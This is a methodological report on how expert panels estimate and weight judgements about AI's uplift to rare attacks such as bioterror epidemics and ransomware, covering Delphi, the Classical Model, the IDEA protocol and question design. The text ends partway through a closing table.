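# Scoring and weighting experts who estimate how much AI raises the risk of unprecedented attacks

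## What an uplift estimate is and why experts have to supply it

An uplift estimate is a number for how much access to artificial intelligence raises the risk of an attack. If the attack were common, analysts could try to estimate it from past cases. For attacks that have never happened, they ask a panel of experts, and the result depends on which experts they ask and how they combine the answers.

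The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest study, as of mid-2025, of expert views on whether large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could help people use bioweapons. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

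The answers came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity surveyed for the full study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). A separate group of 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave similar numbers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so every expert counts equally, however accurate their past predictions were.

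Experts disagree widely on these estimates. In a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists on a similar question, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again found a median of 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. When answers vary this much, a rule that gives some respondents more weight than others can greatly change the combined estimate.

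### What the numbers refer to

Uplift is the amount by which access to AI raises an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or harm done, compared with the same attacker without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the gain in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It measures uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means that AI adds nothing. If the person could do nothing without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning sign in its own right.

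The baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability in question. A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes some condition holds, in this case that AI matches the virologists. Dividing the panel's conditional estimate by its baseline gives a fivefold uplift in risk, and subtracting the baseline gives an uplift of 1.2 percentage points a year. An unprecedented attack is one of a kind or scale that has never occurred, so it has no past frequency.

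The fivefold figure is rough, because the survey's 0.3% was an unconditional forecast that already included each expert's belief about whether AI would pass the test. If an expert says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes, and gives AI a 10% chance of passing, those forecasts imply a risk of about 0.17% if AI doesn't pass, which makes the uplift ninefold. A model that can match top virologists can presumably do other things too, and part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may come from experts taking those other abilities into account. The forecasts also cover more than attacks, because Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory releases as "human-caused."

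The condition had already come true. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

### Why neither attack records nor AI tests give the answer

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that bioterrorist attacks of any kind have been very rare. No lone attacker has ever started an epidemic. An empty record is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the yearly chance of an event were a constant 0.3%, fifty years without one would have a probability of 86%. At 1.5%, the probability would still be 47%, so the record barely helps us choose between the two rates. The record also comes almost entirely from before capable AI existed, so it offers no comparison between attackers who had it and attackers who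 didn't.

Tests of AI models, by contrast, produce plenty of data, but none of it directly measures how much AI raises the risk of an attack. A benchmark measures what a model can do on its own. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise stops once they succeed, usually without checking what the same people could have done with a search engine. A randomised trial makes that comparison, but researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build weapons, so they use safe proxy tasks, and it is uncertain how closely these relate to building a weapon.

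The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this sort with 153 novices and the models of summer 2025. It found no significant difference in laboratory success between novices with AI and novices with only the internet. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. The forecasters evidently thought that much of what prevents an outbreak lies outside the laboratory.

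Righetti's model of lone attackers makes it easier to see where. It starts from the number of people with a given level of training and multiplies through:

- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom nobody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic

In his scenario of strong AI help, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make the virus rises from about 1% to 11%, which a trial could in principle measure. He also doubles the share of these graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year, and it is hard to think of a trial that could measure that. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that nobody can run controlled experiments on real adversaries.

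Righetti estimates that the yearly probability rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The ranges overlap heavily. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Breaking the question into stages lets critics argue about one input at a time, and it shows which inputs have evidence behind them and which someone still has to supply without it.

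### Quantiles, calibration and informativeness

An expert who is unsure of a quantity can give a best guess and also say how uncertain it is. For example, a taxi driver asked how long a drive to the airport will take might say there is a 5% chance that it takes less than 25 minutes, a 50% chance that it takes less than 35 and a 95% chance that it takes less than 60. These three times are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the drive will take between 25 and 60 minutes.

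One drive is not enough to judge how well she estimates. If she gives ranges for ten different drives and judges her own uncertainty well, about one of the ten true times should fall outside her range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate how often bad luck alone would produce more misses than that. If her stated probabilities are right, she would have three or more misses in ten 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. An expert is well calibrated when the truth falls in each interval between her quantiles about as often as she said it would. If all ten true times fell between her 5% and 50% quantiles, she would have no misses but would still be badly calibrated, because her median estimate would be too long every time.

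Suppose a newcomer answers the same ten questions using a log of every drive made in the city last year. He gives the log's quantiles of 8, 25 and 80 minutes each time. If the ten drives are typical, he is well calibrated, but his answers are uninformative and almost useless to someone with a plane to catch. An expert is more informative the narrower their distribution is compared with a flat background distribution, which treats all values in a plausible range as equally likely. In an example from Colson and Cooke, a 90% range of 0.05 to 0.10 for some proportion is more informative than one of 0.03 to 0.90.

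A third person trusts his navigation app and answers 33, 34 and 36 minutes for the airport, with equally tight ranges for the other trips. Seven of the ten true times fall outside his ranges. His narrow ranges make him the most informative of the three and might well make him sound like the expert in a meeting, but if his stated probabilities were right, a result that bad would happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

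### Two ways to run a panel

The equal-weight approach comes from RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and its first subject was also an unprecedented attack. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The work dates from 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the published account, gives the aim as the most reliable consensus of a group. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The organisers usually report the median or mean of the last round. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey argues that anonymity keeps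 the most talkative member from dominating, and he reports very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. He also defends using the median when there is no way to tell which expert knows more. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group, so by that measure it does no worse than an expert picked at random. Equal weights were never essential to the method, and *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) already listed giving different opinions different weights as a possible refinement.

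Roger Cooke thinks there is often a way to tell which experts deserve more weight. He and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the Classical Model in the 1980s, partly in a research project that the Dutch government funded from 1985 to 1989 (French, 2021). Experts give quantiles for the target questions and for test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Their calibration and informativeness on the test questions determine their weights on the target questions, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get a weight of zero. In an interview in *Building on Foundations* (Nane and Hanea, 2021), Cooke traces the problem to a 1975 US reactor safety study, which published its experts' raw answers and so exposed how far apart they were. He argues that expert judgement should meet the standards of other scientific data. Anyone should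 be able to retrace the calculation, no one should prejudge the experts, the scoring should reward honest answers, and above all observation should be able to prove an expert wrong. Experts commit to the result in advance, and one who later rejects it has to show which of these conditions failed. Cooke says equal weighting rests on the idea that "one expert is as good as another". Data on individual experts give him some support. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) collected the calibration scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% were below 0.05, a common threshold for calling an expert poorly calibrated.

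### Scoring experts when the target question has no answer

So the disagreement is about whether organisers can find out which experts know more. They convene a panel because the target question has no known answer, so they have to test the experts on other questions that do. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that this assumes performance on the test questions predicts performance on the target questions. They also see no reason to think that skill at one type of task carries over to another.

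The assumption is safer for some subjects than for others. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal target, which can be measured in theory but not in practice. Toxicity measurements in other organisms may exist, and test questions about them would draw on much the same knowledge. But Colson and Cooke also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. The number of people who will try to start an epidemic in 2028 depends almost entirely on human behaviour.

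Equal weighting needs no test questions, but that doesn't make its answer better founded. Dalkey's guarantee for the median is weak, because if all 46 experts' estimates are ten times too high, so is the median. He tried his method on almanac questions, whose answers he could look up. He also separated "opinion", for which there is some evidence, from "speculation", for which there is little or none, and found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" is to a decision-maker. It isn't obvious whether a yearly probability of 1.5% is opinion or speculation.

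The 2025 panel answered one question whose answer is now known, when AI would match the virologists, and most members gave dates that were years too late. An organiser could give more weight to the experts who came closest. But those experts may simply have paid more attention to AI than their colleagues did, which would make them better at judging what a model can do in 2028 but perhaps no better at estimating how many people will want to misuse it.

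## Writing questions that experts can answer

Before organisers can score or weight experts, they have to decide what to ask. They can ask for uplift as two probabilities, the risk with the AI capability and the risk without it, or ask only for the ratio or difference between the two. They can also split the attack into steps, ask about each one and multiply the answers. Experts make different mistakes with each format, even though the formats are interchangeable in theory.

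### Probabilities, ratios and differences

Two probabilities are the most useful answer, because the ratio and the difference can both be calculated from them. Organisers can also use them to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. In the 2025 biorisk survey by Williams and colleagues, the medians were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. An expert who gave both numbers can't consistently think that AI has more than a 20% chance of matching the top virologists, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. But each probability depends on matters far outside most experts' fields. For example, a virologist who knows how hard it is to grow influenza still has to guess how many people want to start an epidemic.

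An expert who is asked for a ratio doesn't have to make that guess. She might have good grounds for saying that a model would double the number of people who could make the virus, even if she doesn't know that number. But a ratio doesn't show how much risk the model adds until someone supplies a baseline. With baselines as far apart as those in the survey by Parry and colleagues, a fivefold uplift could add 0.02 percentage points to a baseline of 0.005% or 4 points to a baseline of 1%. Ratios also stop working for more likely events, because an event with a 30% baseline can't become five times as likely.

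Cost-benefit analysis requires the difference between the probabilities of an attack with and without AI. Righetti converts his difference into 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. But an expert who gives only a difference still has to estimate both probabilities, and the organisers never see them. She may also confuse percentages with percentage points. In Righetti's example, the share of graduates able to make a virus rises by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. If she read that as "10% more graduates", she would picture a rise to only 1.1%.

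Organisers who collect two probabilities should calculate each expert's ratio before combining the answers. Suppose one expert goes from 0.1% to 1%, another stays at 0.3% and a third goes from 1% to 2%. The medians are 0.3% and 1%, a ratio of 3.3, but the median of the experts' own ratios is 2. The fivefold uplift in the 2025 survey is a ratio of medians, so the typical respondent's own ratio may have been different.

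### What experts learn from a condition

Most questions about uplift ask "what is the risk if AI passes test X?" The answer usually differs from the amount of risk that the tested ability causes, because an expert who hears that AI has passed the test will also think it likely that AI is progressing fast, that other companies have similar models, and that other software for biologists has improved.

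Suppose an expert thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1% with fast progress and 0.2% with slow progress. She gives AI an 80% chance of passing test X if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. She also thinks that the ability the test measures is useless to attackers. If AI passes, fast progress becomes 89% likely, so her estimate of the yearly risk is 0.91%. If AI fails, her estimate is 0.35%. Her answers are honest and consistent, but dividing the first estimate by the second gives a 2.6-fold uplift from an ability that she thinks has no effect.

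The error can also make uplift look too small. An expert who is certain that AI will pass gives the same forecast for that case as she does overall. If the organisers use her overall forecast as the baseline, they will record no uplift, even if she thinks AI causes most of the risk.

Forecasts can change because of new information alone. After 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the result of Active Site's laboratory trial and saw one another's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. Revising their estimates was a sensible way to treat the evidence, but the trial didn't make the world safer, because it didn't change the models or the people who might misuse them.

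Whether this matters depends on who is asking. A health ministry that is deciding how much vaccine to stockpile wants to know how high the risk is if AI passes the test, and it can ignore the reason. A company that is deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would cause. For the company, organisers can describe two worlds that differ only in the decision:

> A company has a model that passes test X. A coin toss decides whether the company releases the model in January 2028 or never. Other companies' models, the law and the safeguards on this model are the same in both cases. What is the probability of an epidemic in 2029 in each case?

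Since the model exists in both cases, the expert can't infer anything about AI progress from its release. Without the coin toss, the expert might also take a company's choice to release the model as a sign that the company had found it safe. The question also has to state the comparison explicitly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities specified a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds from the same year specified no comparison.

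Even if the questions are well worded, only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the company releases the model, nobody finds out what would have happened if it hadn't, so the forecast for that case is void. Uplift is a comparison between the two cases, so no one can score it directly. An expert can also exaggerate the risk in a case that she expects never to happen, because that forecast won't be scored if she is right.

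### The 2025 biorisk survey

Williams and colleagues asked for absolute probabilities. They recruited their 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The experts and superforecasters first gave overall forecasts for 2028, then estimated the risk again for 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had reached a particular capability, such as matching the virologists.

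In each scenario, AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, so the scenarios put AI progress at least four years ahead of their expectations. The same scenarios contained little new information for experts who had expected early success. Some of the spread in the answers may therefore come from disagreement about AI progress rather than about biology or terrorism.

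The researchers also asked about safeguards. They told participants to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. At 50%, the experts' median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

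This scenario produced a median of 1.25%, lower than the 1.5% for the virology test. That is strange, because an AI that has taught half of all non-experts to make influenza sounds more dangerous than one that has matched virologists on a test. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it could also appear if experts treated the test result as a sign of general AI progress and the influenza result as a fact about one skill.

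Comparing the 0.4% risk with safeguards to the 0.3% baseline can overstate how much of AI's effect the safeguards would remove, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. To find out how much of the effect remains, organisers would need an estimate of the risk with the same screening laws but without the AI capability. If that were 0.1%, for example, AI would still be quadrupling the risk.

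A later survey gives a rough check on whether experts' estimates move as their conditional forecasts imply. AI had already matched the virologists on the test when Parry and colleagues began their survey, so the first panel's conditional forecast implied a median nearer 1.5%. The median was still 0.3%, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels weren't the same, and some of the later respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, the first panel seems to have taken the condition to mean much more than a test score.

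### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Splitting an attack into steps lets each expert answer questions about the part they know. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of getting the materials, a 0.2 chance of then making the weapon and a 0.1 chance of then releasing it successfully. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. If AI raises each chance by half, they become 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, and the product is about 2.0%. Someone who judged the attack as a whole could easily miss that these increases make the attacker 3.4 times as likely to succeed.

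Errors multiply in the same way. An expert who overstates each of the three original chances by 20% ends up with 1.04% instead of 0.6%, which is 73% too high. With six steps, her answer would be about three times the correct figure. If she overstates one step by 20% and understates another by 20%, the errors almost cancel. So splitting a question helps when an expert's mistakes are unrelated and hurts when she is too optimistic or too pessimistic on every step. The ratio is safer than the difference when the same errors affect her estimates with and without AI. If she overstates every step by 20% in both cases, her ratio is still 3.4, while her difference is 73% too large. If she overstates only the chances with AI, her ratio rises to 5.8.

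Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one applies to an attacker who has completed the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of their cyberattack model this way. Experts may instead answer for attackers in general, which can make the product far too low. If skill alone decided who succeeds, the 10% of attackers who could manage the hardest step could also manage the others, so 10% would complete the attack instead of 0.6%. If AI then raised each chance by half, the share who succeed would go from 10% to 15%, a ratio of only 1.5. Ignoring this kind of dependence therefore understates the risk and overstates the uplift.

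Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. Suppose they have a 30% chance of breaking into a network by phishing and a 20% chance of breaking in through a software flaw. If they can try both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. An organiser who leaves out a route will underestimate the attackers' chance of completing the step.

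### Righetti's lone attackers

In his model for the nonprofit GovAI, Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people and counts only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five. The survey used a threshold of 100,000 deaths but included accidents and larger groups, so his baseline of 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are estimates of different things.

Righetti's condition consists of two hypothetical trial results. In one, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of graduates who can make influenza virus within three months. In the other, graduates with AI spend two weeks planning an attack, and judges chosen by the US national security community give their plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. Because trials like these compare people with and without AI, the condition describes an effect of AI. Righetti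 also specifies that AI's contribution must be large compared with that of other tools, and that nobody has added safeguards in response.

He then changes the inputs that he thinks AI would affect:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
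| Could also get past screening, police and other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

About 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic, with or without AI. Multiplying these central values gives a yearly risk of 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's own figures of 0.15% and 1.05% come from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range.

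The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the people whom AI adds are not biology PhDs. In his baseline, biology PhDs are a small minority of the people who could carry out an attack, but he assumes that they are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, so they account for about three quarters of the risk.

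Only part of the uplift follows from the stated trial results. Changing only the graduates' success in the laboratory raises the risk from 0.16% to about 0.5%. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement that AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Without that last assumption, the risk with AI would be 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase depends on how AI affects people's willingness to attack.

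He had little evidence for that input. Past weapons plots suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, and assassination attempts on US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. The survey's answers went as high as 100 per million, and he suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. He had the same trouble with the question of whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists. Some people answered above 95% and cited COVID-19, although a virus to which most people now have some immunity might not start a new pandemic. He gave both sets of answers little weight, which is reasonable, but it means the person building the model decided which experts had understood the questions.

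Righetti uses judgement to account for dependence. People who can make a virus are probably more capable than average, so he raises his estimate of their chance of avoiding detection. AI would let less capable people complete the laboratory stage, which should lower that chance, but it would also help them plan. He assumes these two effects cancel out, so the success rate in the table's third row stays the same. As a result, the planning trial in his condition has no separate effect on the final number.

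The choice of outcome matters as well. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A panel that estimated only the chance of an epidemic would miss most of the increase in expected deaths. Anterola and colleagues looked at biological risk with a similar structure and declined to set a numerical threshold because they thought the evidence was too thin. Righetti's wide ranges partly support this view, but a decision-maker who refuses to use a number still has to decide how much protection is enough.

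### SaferAI's benchmark questions

Instead of trials, the French nonprofit SaferAI starts from benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new model. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), describes a criminal group that sends phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware and steals data or money. The study divides this scenario into the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack.

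The pilot covered only the malware step. The researchers told the experts that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success, a figure from professional forecasters. They showed the experts five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each exercise, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

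Those ranges come from very few people. Nine experts took part, but two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question, which left five final answers for the fourth exercise. The experts had worked in two separate groups. The three in one group answered 55%, 60% and 60%, while both in the other answered 33%. The first group thought that a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that real malware development is messier than any exercise, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

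The wording was also unclear. Experts asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had, and they made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. One expert first answered 75% for the easiest exercise, then 30% after the discussion. Some participants said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their answer each time. Another expert went down from 45% to 40% between the second and third exercises because the third seemed more tedious than creative. Presenting the exercises in random order would remove the nudge, but experts might then find it harder to keep their answers consistent.

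*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) made the question more precise. A model can "solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and it mostly fails at anything harder. Experts answer for about five levels of difficulty. The organisers also encourage them to consider what else a model that good could do. This brings in some of the extra information that a causal question should exclude, but it is sensible because criminals would have the whole model, not just the ability that the benchmark measures. Experts should still leave out information about the rest of the world, such as what rival models can do.

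Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark, but two experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the steps, and their combined answers may describe an attack that makes no sense. Murray and colleagues therefore don't split a step if choosing its parts would add more error than asking about it directly. When they simulate the attack, they take all the inputs for each run from one expert, so that the early and later steps reflect the same view of the attack. They leave out routes that nobody has listed, which biases the risk estimate downwards. They also ignore the likelihood that more criminals will try when success is easier, an effect that Righetti added by hand.

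A cybersecurity expert was given twelve baseline probabilities, three of them falsified along with the reasons for them, to test whether reviewers would notice bad numbers. He objected to all three, which is a good sign for the baselines, but he was only one expert and was not asked to judge AI uplift. Checking the uplift estimates against real attacks is harder, because AI models and attack rates are changing at the same time. For example, SaferAI's model predicts that certain criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve every task in the hacking benchmark BountyBench. Security firms could see such a rise in their data, but they would still have to work out how much of it was due to AI.

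## Collecting estimates in an equal-weight panel

Once organisers have written their questions, they recruit experts, who usually answer them twice. SaferAI uses a variant of Delphi called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in which the experts talk to each other once before giving a final answer. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces the protocol to Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions.

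### From recruitment to the final answer

Distinction in a field is a poor guide to who estimates well, even though inviting the most distinguished people is the obvious way to recruit a panel. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) cite research from many fields in which experience, education and peer recommendations didn't correlate with good judgement under uncertainty. One person sometimes beats the group, but organisers can rarely tell in advance who it will be, so they look for a varied group. For a study of the Great Barrier Reef, the researchers emailed 305 people and asked those who signed up to name three experts and three people who wouldn't be considered experts but might know something useful. Seventy-six people took part.

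Panels on AI uplift have fewer people to choose from. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report the view of a workshop of 22 specialists that a meaningful estimate takes deep knowledge of both AI and the field at risk, and that few people have both. Those who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline, because a specialist who thinks AI is useless to criminals has little reason to spend weeks estimating how much it helps them.

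At the briefing, organisers explain the questions and let the experts practise. SaferAI also gives them forecasting advice and short calibration exercises, because a hacking expert may never have put a number on a belief. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the experts have made their first estimates, since experts anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. SaferAI can't fully follow this advice, because its experts need a baseline before they can say how much AI changes it. Organisers could instead ask each expert for their own baseline first, but this would add questions.

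The experts then answer alone and write down their reasons. The facilitator shows them how their estimates compare and leads a discussion. The experts clear up different readings of the question and challenge each other's evidence, but they don't try to reach a consensus. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a final estimate, and the organisers combine these arithmetically. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in bioengineering, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

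### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

To estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks that a ransomware group attempts in a year, IDEA organisers ask four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

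Experts give their bounds before their best guess because those who start with a best guess tend to set their bounds too close to it. Asking for "plausible" bounds discourages ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. Confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which hardly any expert means.

Many people find these questions easier than naming a 5% quantile, but their answers come back at different confidence levels. Organisers can convert them all to one level, such as 90%, by stretching or shrinking each side of the range in proportion:

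> new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90% ÷ confidence
>
> new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90% ÷ confidence

Suppose one expert gives a range of 20 to 60 attacks, a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence. Another gives a range of 10 to 50, the same best guess and 90% confidence. Both ranges are 40 attacks wide, but the first expert is less confident. Rescaling both ranges to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the first expert's range by 1.5. That range becomes 15 to 75, and the second expert's range stays the same.

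The rule is crude and can leave the range too narrow. It multiplies the width of a 60% interval by 1.5 to get a 90% interval, but on a bell curve the 90% interval is almost twice as wide. The rule can also produce impossible numbers. If an expert gives a lowest value of 5, a best guess of 30 and 50% confidence, the new lowest value is −15, which the organisers have to replace with zero.

SaferAI instead fits a probability distribution to each expert's four answers. Hemming and colleagues leave open whether a "best guess" is the mean, the median or the most likely value, so the analyst has to choose, and SaferAI chooses the most likely value. When an expert thinks the number could be far higher than the best guess but not far lower, the mean of the fitted distribution will be above the best guess.

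When organisers ask for the probability of a single event, such as an epidemic in 2028, they drop the fourth question. Otherwise they would be asking for the probability that a probability lies in some range, which few people can answer sensibly.

### SaferAI's ransomware panel

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to estimate how much AI would help ransomware criminals, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In their scenario, groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software exposed to the internet, and steal data as well as encrypting it.

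The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten inputs: the number of groups, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance of success at each of six steps, the size of the ransom and the victim's recovery costs. Each expert estimated every input for five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest benchmark task that the AI could solve. Each of these 50 estimates had four parts, so every expert had to supply about 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons.

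The researchers left out every step with a baseline of at least 85%, where AI could add little. Each round still had about three days' worth of questions, based on Hemming and colleagues' recommended limit of 15 to 20 per day of face-to-face work. The experts answered them in their own time over a longer period. Between rounds, they met online for discussions led by superforecasters.

The experts disagreed most about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of criminal groups has no obvious upper limit. But they also disagreed about what AI would change. Some expected it to bring in new groups. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because the ransomware gang LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang without a reputation has trouble making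 credible threats. The experts agreed that AI could save time on finding flaws and writing attack code, but some doubted that criminals would use that time for more attacks, which might attract attention.

One of the most disputed probabilities was the chance that the victim pays, which had a baseline of about 30%. Some experts thought AI would help criminals find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands, especially in English. Others thought payment depends on company policy, and that professional police negotiators would easily outmatch an AI. Many found it hard to estimate negotiating skill from a hacking benchmark. A larger panel of similar experts would probably have had the same difficulty.

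Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made the criminals much worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. That seems likely, but an expert could also believe that unreliable tools hinder criminals, a reason sometimes given by the language models that SaferAI used as simulated experts. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability on one input. That would make sense if the input had little to do with technical skill, but the expert may also have been tired after dozens of questions.

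To combine the answers, the researchers' simulation picks one of the nine experts at random for each run, with equal chances. This weights the experts equally, with each supplying about a ninth of the runs, but it doesn't give them equal influence on the average. At least three quarters of the runs gave a risk below the mean, which can happen when a few estimates are very high. If eight experts say that AI will double the damage and one says that it will multiply it by 100, the mean is a thirteenfold increase, and most of it comes from one expert.

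### Whether a second round improves accuracy

In Dalkey's experiments with almanac questions at RAND, a second round after anonymous feedback made the group's answer more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it less accurate. People tended to change their answers more if they were further from the group's median, and also if they were further from the truth, presumably because they were less sure of themselves. The second tendency is why the group improved, since moving towards the median alone would have increased agreement without making the median much more accurate. On an uplift question, nobody may know enough for this to happen.

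In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about things such as starfish density, water temperature and turtle strandings, and later checked the answers against monitoring data. They randomly assigned the 76 participants to eight groups. The second round improved both individual and group estimates, partly because the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording, and pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones. But all eight groups followed the same procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having more time to think. The reef is also regularly monitored, so participants who guessed badly could learn from past measurements, whereas experts on unprecedented attacks have no such record to consult.

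Better individual estimates are weak evidence that the group has learned anything. Suppose the true chance that an attack succeeds is 30%, and four experts estimate it:

| | Answers | Average answer | Average error of an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 50% | 25 points |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% | 50% | 20 points |
| Everyone moves halfway to the highest answer | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 65% | 35 points |

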